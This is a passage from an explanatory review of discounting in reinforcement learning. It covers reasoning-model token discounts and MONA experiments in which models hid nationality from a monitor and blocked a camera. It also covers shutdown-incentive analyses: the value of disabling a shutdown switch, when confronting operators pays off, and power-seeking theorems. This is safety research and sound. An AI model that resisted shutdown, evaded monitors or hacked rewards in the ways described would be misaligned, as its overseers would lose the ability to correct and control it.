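Another option is to replace the original goal with a discounted one. In the discounted version of LTL that Alur and colleagues studied in 2023, each temporal operator has its own discount factor λ below 1, and a run gets a score between 0 and 1. For "eventually p", a run scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n. For "eventually always p", a run gets the score of its best unbroken stretch of p. A stretch of m steps starting at step n scores λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), where λ₁ is the discount factor for "eventually" and λ₂ is the one for "always".

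Temporal-logic goals that include a discount factor λ are PAC-learnable without any knowledge of the transition probabilities. Because λ is part of the goal, it doesn't have to be set high enough to meet some other requirement, but the designer does have to want the discounting. With both factors at 0.99, a robot that gets up at step 10, stays upright for 100 steps and then falls for good scores 0.57, while one that gets up at step 100 and never falls again scores 0.37. Only the second robot satisfies the original, undiscounted goal. Likewise, "eventually reach the goal" at λ = 0.99 favours the risky route over the safe one, exactly as discounted reward does.

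If all operators share the same discount factor λ, a reward machine can express the formula as an ordinary discounted sum. Some optimal policy then needs only finite memory, and it can be computed when the MDP is known. The memory it needs may grow with λ. Alur and colleagues give the example of "always p, and eventually not p", which no run can satisfy in ordinary LTL. If p holds for the first k steps and then stops, the discounted score is the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. The best policy keeps p true until λᵏ is about one half, so it must count to 69 at λ = 0.99 and to 693 at λ = 0.999. If operators in the same formula have different discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory, and how to compute one for a known MDP is an open problem.

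A fixed time limit also makes goals learnable, and simple algorithms exist for a version of LTL that applies to finite runs. But some distinctions between goals disappear when there is a last step. For example, "visit the charger infinitely often" and "eventually stay at the charger for good" both mean only that the robot is at the charger when time runs out.

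## Short horizons in training and the planning of trained agents

Most of the problems so far came from setting γ too low for what the designer wanted. Designers still train with low discount factors, sometimes with good reason. If an algorithm has an exact model of its environment, planning further ahead only takes more computing time. But when it estimates the model from data, the estimation errors affect every step of the plan, and a high γ gives those errors more weight.

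Suppose a shop recommends one of two products to each customer. Product A earns 0.6 and product B earns 0.5, and a big spender adds 1 in either case. Half of all customers are big spenders, and the recommendations have no effect on who comes next. A learner that has tried each product ten times may see seven big spenders arrive after B and five after A. It then estimates that recommending B brings 0.2 more big spenders at the next step. With a discount factor of γ, that adds 0.2γ to B's estimated value, so the learner recommends B whenever γ exceeds 0.5 and loses 0.1 per step for as long as it runs. Random variation leads to the wrong product 25% of the time at γ = 0.99, 0.6% of the time at γ = 0.2, and never at γ = 0. The short-sighted learner therefore earns more on average, even over the long run.

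### When a shorter plan gives a better policy

Whether a lower discount factor helps depends on the environment. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, split the loss into two parts. The bias is the loss from planning with a low γ in the true environment, and the variance is the additional loss from planning in an estimated one. They measure both at the Blackwell threshold, γ\*, so even short-sighted plans are judged by a far-sighted standard.

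Let κ be the largest difference in value between two states under the policy that is optimal at γ. Let d be the largest share of next-state probability that shifts when the agent replaces the low-γ policy's action with the threshold policy's action. Then

bias ≤ dκ(γ\* − γ) / [(1−γ\*)(1 − γ\*(1−d))].

In the shop, d is 0, so planning with γ = 0 has no bias. This supports the common practice of treating some recommendation problems as a series of unconnected choices.

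The bound on the variance has a similar term plus ε(1−γ)/(1−γ\*), where ε is the loss at γ from using the estimated model. For a fixed ε, this second term grows as γ falls. A lower γ therefore helps only if it reduces the estimation error enough to outweigh that growth, as it does in the shop. A designer cannot check this in advance, because computing the bound requires knowing the true environment.

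The case for a low γ may be stronger when the agent sees only part of the state. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, each with three possible next states. They then merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one observations and lowered γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the optimal policy changed, which gave the threshold. Thresholds tended to fall as the number of observations fell, and with a single observation γ = 0 was enough to produce the optimal policy. The agent also lost less value from a low γ when it saw less of the state, although the average loss was only a few per cent of the optimal value to begin with.

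These thresholds apply to the merged MDPs, in which the agent is assumed to be equally likely to be in any of the states behind an observation. This assumption can hide the value of planning. For example, an agent that sees nothing might move between two rooms by going left or right. Going left always earns 0.6. Going right earns 1 if the agent is already in the right-hand room and 0 otherwise. In the merged MDP, the expected reward is 0.5 for going right and 0.6 for going left, so going left is optimal at every γ. In the actual rooms, an agent that always goes right earns 1 per step after the first.

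Their second experiment scored agents on the actual task, balancing a pole in CartPole. They trained 150 agents with five discount factors (γ) from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, then tested each agent on 100 new runs. Without noise, γ = 0.98 gave the longest balancing times. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task. The moderate-noise result is direct evidence that a shorter horizon can improve an undiscounted score, but it comes from one simple task with ten agents per setting.

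### Discounting in one half of the algorithm

Even with plenty of data, a neural network may learn better from a discounted signal. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, studied this in methods that train two components together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow each action. After an action at step t, the algorithm changes the action's probability in proportion to

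(γ_actor)ᵗ × the critic's estimate, computed with γ_critic.

To maximise the discounted sum of rewards from the start of an episode, an agent should use the same discount factor γ in both its critic and its actor. Most programs discount in the critic but not in the actor, which is the same as setting γ_actor = 1. With γ = 0.99, the actor's update should weight an action at step 500 by 0.99^500 ≈ 0.007, but these programs weight it by 1.

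Zhang and colleagues first took the undiscounted return as the goal, which makes discounting in the critic an error. They trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on six simulated robot tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and 30 runs per setting. The best discount factor for the critic was below 1 on every task, and a factor of 1 usually reduced performance.

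Lower variance explains part of the advantage of discounting the critic. A critic trained on whole-episode returns has to fit the randomness of every later reward, and discounting shrinks the contribution of those rewards. But the advantage remained when the critic learned from only one step at a time, which involves much less randomness. Zhang and colleagues then gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should reduce variance further. The extra transitions did little harm with a critic discount of 0.99, but with a discount of 1 they caused a large drop in performance on four of the six tasks. This suggests that the undiscounted critic generalised poorly to states it had not trained on.

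Another test replaced discounting with an undiscounted sum over the next H steps, with H between 16 and 1,024. The best H was usually below 1,024 when the network had to learn only the horizons up to H, but when it always learned all 1,024, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. So the network could represent long-horizon values, but the features that suit them seem harder to find. Consistent with this, a calculation without sampling on a chain of 100 states, with 30 random features each, showed that the best possible fit to the true values became worse as γ rose.

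When the goal is a discounted return, leaving the factor γᵗ out of the actor's update is an error. Standard PPO, which omits it, still beat the corrected version on 8 of 12 tasks, made by pairing two robots with six discount factors. Zhang and colleagues suspected that late steps help the network learn useful features even though they barely count towards the goal. To test this, they reversed the sign of the reward once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which happens after about 300 steps at γ = 0.99. This made late experience misleading, and the corrected version won by a large margin on 10 of the 12 tasks.

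So a program may not be maximising anything discounted by the γ in its settings. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Nota and Thomas that the usual mixed update does not follow the gradient of any fixed objective. They describe the question of what the update does optimise as an open problem.

### Discounting the tokens of a reasoning model

Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token, a word or piece of a word, takes time and computing power to produce. If training rewards only the final answer, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens earns the same reward as one after 200. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens.

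For γ close to 1, the expected reward is roughly

p × [1 − (1−γ)L],

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the mean number of reasoning tokens in correct ones. Accuracy comes first and length breaks ties, as in the ladder of criteria that ends in Blackwell optimality. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any class of policies, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy in the class and, among the policies that share it, the shortest correct answers. They also prove that such a policy exists if the class is finite. The restriction to a class matters because a given network cannot represent every policy. A larger network might offer a short solution that a smaller one lacks.

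The safe range for γ can be narrow. If a model can solve a type of problem with probability 0.9 in 500 tokens or 0.85 in 300, discounting favours the more accurate method only if γ²⁰⁰ exceeds 0.85/0.9, so γ must be above 0.9997. Accuracy may also vary smoothly with length. For example, a model might be able to cut its answers from 1,000 tokens to 1,000 − 500x, for any x between 0 and 1, with accuracy falling from 0.8 to 0.8 − x². For any γ below 1, the policy that maximises discounted reward then loses some accuracy, about 0.04 percentage points at γ = 0.9999 and 3.6 at γ = 0.999. This class of policies is infinite and has no Blackwell-optimal policy. Ayoub and colleagues get a finite class by considering models that always output their most probable token, which is how they test them. Training adjusts the probabilities themselves, so the theorem describes the best policy available at deployment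 but does not guarantee that training finds it.

Discounting also gives a model no incentive to shorten wrong answers, because a reward of zero stays zero at any length. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but the penalty would also apply to failed attempts and could teach a model to give up early on hard questions.

In the experiments, only reasoning tokens counted towards K. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, because models sometimes dropped required formatting or cut zeros from long numbers. A penalty on rapid change kept the models from collapsing into very short answers. The discounted runs generated more answers per question when needed so that both methods trained on similar amounts of text.

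| Model | Test | Accuracy (%), undiscounted → discounted | Mean tokens, undiscounted → discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 |
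| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy barely changed on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Those two tests provide the strongest evidence, with three training runs per setting and ten evaluations of each. The large gains on AMC and AIME are less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there is fewer than two problems.

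Ayoub and colleagues also chose γ in a way that favours equal accuracy. Among the discount factors that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, they picked the one that gave the shortest answers. The results therefore show that trial and error can find a γ that shortens these models' answers without reducing accuracy. When they varied γ for another model, lower values reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy.

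### Deliberately short-sighted training

Short horizons can also make agents safer. An agent that maximises reward over many steps may find a plan that scores well but that its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking when the plan needs at least two steps that would not achieve the score separately. They propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which trains each action only on its immediate reward, equivalent to setting γ = 0. An overseer adds a second reward, the approval, based on how useful the action looks for the future. The overseer judges the action before seeing its consequences.

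An agent trained with MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) can still learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer rewards steps that look promising. But training gives it no incentive to prepare a trick whose benefit comes later. Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with causal diagrams. An ordinary agent can gain by influencing any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can gain only through its current state, reward and approval. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

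The MONA paper compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests checked that they were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training led the model to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. With MONA, the reward for the code did not affect the training of the test-writing step, and the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough tests that it had not seen. The model started from a prompt telling it to program badly, since it was otherwise too good at the task to leave room for learning.

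In the second setting, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities, and so scored higher than the summaries should have allowed. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and was about as good as possible without using nationality.

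Farquhar and colleagues say the ordinary model learned to evade a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. But in one experiment they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentions earned a reward, and the model still hid nationality in its tone. This weakens their explanation: the evidence for a hidden code between the two steps is strong, but the monitor may not have caused it.

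The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Blocking the camera let the agent score twice, which was worthwhile if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to block it, and fully myopic ones did not. The approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended, so the test assumed an overseer who knew what good behaviour looked like. When the approval contained random errors, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at least one horizon still gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

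The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scored the result. The agent learned to convey nationality to that copy, and the reward hacking returned even though the training was still myopic.

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit in a single step, such as writing code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns stored answers. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check. For the systems of early 2025, they preferred better monitoring and did not recommend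 MONA.

### Why the discount in training does not fix an agent's patience

These studies involve three separate quantities. The discount factor in training determines how much a later reward influences the learning of an earlier action. The episode length determines which rewards the agent can receive during training. The agent's time preference is how the trained agent weighs earlier outcomes against later ones, including in situations it never encountered in training.

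| Experiment | Discount in training | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, robots | 0.9 to 1 in the critic, usually none in the actor | 1,000 steps |
| Lefebvre and Durand, CartPole | 0 to 0.98 | 500 steps |
| Ayoub and colleagues, main tests | none, or a discount on reasoning tokens | 786 to 4,096 tokens |
| Farquhar and colleagues, language models under MONA | 0 between steps | 2 steps |

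Short episodes can limit an agent's planning horizon even when γ is 1. The reasoning models in these experiments were trained without discounting, but each episode was a single answer, so they had no reward to gain after the answer ended. The investing agent described earlier learned never to invest because its episodes lasted only ten steps, and a higher γ could not have changed that.

An agent trained with γ = 0 can still be far-sighted. Suppose the designer works out the long-run value of every action at γ = 0.999 and gives that value as an immediate reward. An agent trained with γ = 0 picks the action with the highest reward, so it behaves exactly like a far-sighted one. MONA's approval rewards do this approximately, using human judgement. Foresight can also come from data. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next token still produce coherent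 paragraphs.

An observer cannot infer an exact γ from a finished policy, which usually fits a range of discount factors. If every choice in training involves a delay of ten steps and a doubling of reward, agents trained at γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999 learn the same behaviour. Training does not determine which of these discount factors a network's behaviour will match when it first faces a delay of 1,000 steps, because that depends on how the network generalises.

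The effect of discounting also depends on the unit it is applied to. Ayoub and colleagues discount per token, so their training favours a 300-token solution over an equally accurate 500-token one. It does not reward the model for preferring £100 today to £110 next year, or for recommending a quick repair over a lasting one. Such preferences could change as a side effect, but the experiments measured only accuracy and length. None of the four experiments in the table tested whether a trained agent, given an unfamiliar task, would give up a smaller reward soon for a larger one much later.

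Such a test would have to vary the delays. An agent that is indifferent between 100 now and 110 in a year has a γ of about 0.91 per year for that choice. If it is also indifferent between 100 in ten years and 110 in eleven, its choices fit exponential discounting. If it would rather wait for the 110 in the second case, its choices fit hyperbolic discounting better. A language model's answers to such questions are weak evidence on their own. The model may be reproducing what people typically say or applying an interest rate, and it may act differently when its own actions affect when the reward arrives.

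### Inferring goals without knowing the discounting

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, which requires an assumption about how the agent discounts. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards can be wrong too. Suppose an agent stays at A, where it receives a reward of 1 per step, and ignores B, which is 100 steps away. An observer who assumes γ = 0.999 concludes that B's reward is less than 1.11 per step. If the agent's γ is really 0.99, B's reward could be as high as 2.73 per step. A far-sighted assistant that relies on the observer's estimate might leave the agent at A when B would be much better for it.

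A smaller mistake about γ can be just as harmful. Suppose an agent can take 10 now or wait one step for 12. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the agent waits. A second agent can also take 10 now, but if it waits, it receives 90 immediately and loses 88 one step later. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 90 − 0.9 × 88 = 10.8 to this agent too, so observing this choice cannot distinguish the two agents. At γ = 0.91, waiting is worth 10.92 to the first agent, which still waits, but 9.92 to the second, which takes the 10.

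Potential shaping turns the first reward function into the second by adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Φ can be any function of the state, and here it is 100 while the agent is waiting and 0 otherwise. The additions cancel out over time for an agent with discount factor γ, but leave a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(next state) at every step for an agent with a different discount factor γ′. A large enough Φ makes this remainder outweigh the original reward, however close γ′ is to γ.

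Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a general theorem about inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor γ. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the functions rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. If the observer's γ is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. The theorem covers optimal agents and the two most common models of agents that choose with some randomness. Misjudging the amount of randomness in those two models does not cause this problem.

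This is a worst-case result. Few observers would explain a simple wait by a reward of 90 followed by a loss of 88. An observer with good reason to expect simple rewards could rule out such explanations, but this helps only if it doesn't also rule out the agent's true reward.

People may not discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

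The agent's behaviour depends on how it deals with this conflict. A "resolute" agent keeps to its first plan and exercises. A "naïve" one joins and then goes home. A "sophisticated" one foresees that it would not exercise and never joins. All three have the same rewards and discounting. An observer who assumes exponential discounting would have to conclude that the naïve agent does not mind paying for a membership it never uses. If the observer assumes γ = 0.9, they would infer from the sophisticated agent's refusal to join that the benefit of exercise is at most 19, when it is really 30.

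Even when the agent's discounting is known, several reward functions fit its behaviour equally well, and these can lead to different policies when used by a planner that discounts differently. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the randomised versions of all three types, this happens in almost every environment with episodes of limited length, provided that the agent and the planner give different relative weights to the first two steps. An assistant that discounts exponentially therefore cannot rely on rewards learned from a person who discounts hyperbolically, even if it has modelled that person perfectly.

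The method described earlier for inferring γ from a policy requires known rewards, and inferring rewards requires a known γ. When both are unknown, an agent that passes up a large distant reward may be impatient or may not want that reward. Observing what the agent chooses when the same reward is offered at several delays can help separate the two explanations, as long as its rewards and its way of discounting stay the same.

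## Patience and the incentive to resist or seek shutdown

When an operator switches an agent off, the agent stops collecting reward. How much it would give up to prevent this depends on γ. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and after each step the operator shuts it down with probability p. A constant chance of ending acts like extra discounting, so the agent's expected discounted reward is 1/(1−γ(1−p)), compared with 1/(1−γ) if nobody could shut it down. Removing the risk for good is therefore worth

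1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

| γ | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.01 | Shutdown certain after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.83 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 49.75 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 90.8 | 909 | 999 |

With a per-step shutdown probability of p = 0.01, removing the risk of shutdown is worth 8% of the risk-free total at γ = 0.9, 50% at γ = 0.99 and 91% at γ = 0.999. When p is much smaller than 1−γ, the value is roughly γp/(1−γ)², so it grows with the square of the effective horizon, whereas it grows only in proportion to the horizon when shutdown is certain. Patience therefore matters most for precautions against a shutdown that is unlikely or far off. An agent with γ = 0.9 gains almost nothing by disabling a switch that somebody might use one day, but it would still give up nearly nine steps' worth of reward to stop an operator who is about to use it.

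*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses the same effective discount factor, γ(1−p), to compare an agent that accepts a one-off loss to confront its operators with one that never confronts them.

The calculation assumes that the attempt always works. If a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, the agent gains by trying only when its chance of success exceeds (1−γ)/(1−γ(1−p)). At p = 0.01, this threshold is 92% for γ = 0.9, 50% for γ = 0.99 and 9% for γ = 0.999, so a more patient agent can gain from attempts that are less likely to succeed.

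The model leaves out other factors that could change the answer. The agent may be able to lower p by working well, its goal may give weight to what its overseers want, or shutting down may serve the goal. In this model, the direction of the incentive depends on the goal, and γ only affects its size. If the agent loses 1 per step instead of gaining 1, every value in the table changes sign, and the agent would give up the same amounts to keep the possibility of shutdown.

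### How many reward functions favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies how common it is for a reward function to make staying on optimal. The paper takes a reward function and lists every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if, in every such list, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. "Most reward functions" in the paper's theorems refers to this count, which doesn't show which reward functions training is likely to produce.

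Suppose an agent can either shut down or walk through a corridor to any of nine rooms, where it can stay for ever. Each state gives a different reward per step, including shutdown, whose reward measures how well being off serves the goal. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so the agent chooses shutdown if its reward is higher than the corridor's. This is true for half of the ways to assign the rewards to the states. When γ is close to 1, only the state where the agent ends up matters, so shutdown is optimal only if it has the highest reward of the ten possible final states, which is true for one in ten assignments.

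How close γ must be to 1 for staying on to be optimal depends on the rewards and the distance to them, as in Denis's problems with a small reward nearby and a large one far away. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while the best room gives 1 per step but lies at the end of an unrewarded corridor that takes 100 steps to cross. Staying on is then optimal only when γ exceeds about 0.99895.

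Some of the theorems hold at every γ, but they require an exact symmetry. After relabelling the states, the possible futures after one action must include a copy of every possible future after the other, with the same timing. The corridor example lacks this symmetry because the agent reaches the shutdown state one step sooner than it can reach any room. The theorems that apply to more environments cover only average reward, the limit at γ = 1, where timing no longer matters. They imply that agents that maximise average reward tend not to stay for ever in any one particular state. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's score, make it average-optimal not to walk straight into a ghost. The same theorem implies that a robot tends not to stand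 for ever on any particular spot on the floor, so the result comes from the number of alternatives, not from anything special about shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average optimal value from that state over a range of reward functions, after rescaling and excluding the current state's reward. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2 at every γ. A state from which the agent can stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random rewards. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains power at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work and only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. For a single reward function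 with one best state to stay in, an optimal agent goes to that state at any γ above the Blackwell threshold, but no γ below 1 guarantees this for all reward functions.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the same kind of argument to an agent that meets an unfamiliar situation after training. Suppose the agent has learned a reward function that makes shutdown optimal there. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could keep revisiting makes staying on optimal, provided that γ is high enough, since the agent may need time to reach that state. With many such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has many counterparts that favour staying on. If training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

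### From counting to prediction

That last step depends mainly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which Thorstad (2026) rejects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because training teaches it about stealing in general. Similarly, a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in new situations. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests for this to happen, but the theorem neither assumes nor shows that it does.

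The companion paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises three objections to drawing conclusions about catastrophe from the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. An agent could seek power, in the technical sense of being able to achieve its goals, to save whales.

Another objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but if the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. This would also undermine the argument that agents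 tend to resist shutdown because it is only one state among many.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the reassigned reward functions are not ones the agent could easily have had. Most people would rather help a stranger across the road than rob them. Being able to describe a person with those two values swapped doesn't make it a matter of luck that most people are not like that. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of bad reassignments without making a decent person more likely to commit either.

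This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only in the absence of other information, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good one. The theorems show that avoiding shutdown needs no special goal, such as a drive for self-preservation, but estimating how likely it is requires evidence about what training produces. The objection does not affect the calculation at the start of the section, which concerns an agent with a known goal.

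### Why patient agents pay to avoid or cause shutdown

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences rather than from counts of reward functions. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

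The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely, without affecting anything else. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to be off will try to cause it. Most of the conditions are standard requirements of consistent choice. A more debatable one is that the agent is indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button, all else being equal.

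The Second Theorem shows that useful agents will often have such a preference. Suppose a run is either short or long, the agent finds between 0 and 5 facts in it, and the agent prefers more facts among runs of the same length. Suppose too that its preferences are complete (for any two runs, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z, and likewise for indifference). The agent can then be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run, because if it were indifferent between the short run and two long ones, it would have to be indifferent between those two, although one contains more facts. So in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, the agent prefers one of the runs and has a reason to interfere with the button.

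Interfering usually takes time or energy, and the Third Theorem allows for this cost. It describes a run by the agent's utility at each step, up to the step at which shutdown occurs, if it does. Preferences must be complete and transitive, must not depend on which other options are available, and must depend only on the utilities and the time of shutdown. The agent must also be patient in at least one case. That is, it would give up an amount e at an earlier step to gain ke at a later one, but it would not accept an extra e at the earlier step in return for losing le at the later one. The proof compares four runs:

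| Run | Utility at the earlier step | At the later step |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | i − e | j + ke |
| Base | i | j |
| Borrow | i + e | j − le |
| Stop | i | shutdown |

The first three runs are the same at all other steps, and Stop is the same as Base until the shutdown. A patient agent prefers Invest to Base and Base to Borrow. Because its preferences are complete, it must also rank Base and Stop. If Base is at least as good as Stop, then by transitivity Invest is better than Stop, so the agent will give up e at the earlier step to avoid the later shutdown. If Stop is at least as good as Base, then Stop is better than Borrow, so the agent will forgo an extra e at the earlier step in order to shut down. If the agent is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

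A more patient agent accepts smaller values of k and l, so it will give up more at the earlier step to get the same later gain or avoid the same later loss.

Thornley describes an agent whose utility at each step is the number of facts it finds. The agent is patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1, and it is indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after one more step in which it finds nothing. It therefore prefers finding 0 facts at step 1 and 101 at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1 and then shutting down. So it will spend the resources that would have found 50 facts on preventing shutdown at step 2, when it can find 101.

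An agent with exponential discounting will give up 50 facts now to find 101 facts one step later if γ is above about 0.495. At γ = 0.9 it would give up as many as 90 facts, and at γ = 0.99 as many as 99. These limits are close because the agent waits only one step. If it would find the 101 facts 100 steps later, they would be worth about 37 facts now at γ = 0.99 and less than a hundredth of a fact at γ = 0.9.

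The fact-finder resists shutdown because staying on lets it find more facts, while being off is equivalent to finding nothing. An agent that loses 1 per step, as in many tasks where the designer wants a quick finish, has the opposite incentive. Shutdown after the current step would spare it a discounted future loss of γ/(1−γ), so to cause shutdown it would accept an extra immediate loss of up to 9 at γ = 0.9 and up to 999 at γ = 0.999. Greater patience strengthens this incentive, as it does the fact-finder's incentive to prevent shutdown.

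The theorem does not determine whether an agent will resist or seek shutdown. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find an opportunity to do either for a sacrifice it would accept. An agent may be patient in only one case, with a tiny e. Thornley's practical conclusion also depends on the claim that useful agents are patient in many cases.

Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button would be reliable, because there are so many ways to interfere, including misleading arguments, promises, threats and decoy buttons. Training against each one might produce specific aversions with gaps between them. Patience makes these gaps more dangerous, because a patient agent will give up more immediate reward to find them. A general aversion could also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity.

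### When a shutdown request carries information

Thorstad argues that Thornley's setting leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found, and still drop it when its owner asks. The relevant preference is therefore whether the agent would rather be on or off after people have told it to stop.

A shutdown request can change an agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that the operators have noticed a danger the agent has missed, and an agent that gives enough weight to that danger will prefer to shut down. Second, an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to interfering with the shutdown button after a request, which breaks one of the conditions of the First Theorem. Thorstad argues that when continued operation would cause a catastrophe, resisting shutdown takes much more than imperfect alignment, because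 the agent would have to disregard an emphatic warning about an outcome that most goals count as very bad.

The Third Theorem does not use the condition that Thorstad questions. An agent that cares about obeying could violate a different condition by ranking two runs differently even though their utilities and shutdown times match. If the utilities already include the value of obeying, the theorem still holds, but defying a request would lower the agent's utility and might lower it by more than staying on would add. Thorstad's challenge therefore weakens the step from the theorem to a prediction but does not refute the theorem. Making that prediction requires knowing how much weight trained agents give to requests, which neither paper measures.

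### Impatience as a safeguard

If patience makes agents give up more to stay on, designers could make them less patient. Thornley calls this promising but argues that every degree of impatience leaves some problem with usefulness or with shutdown. Even a barely patient agent will sacrifice something in some case to interfere with the shutdown button, and it is at best barely useful. The approach works only if interfering always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

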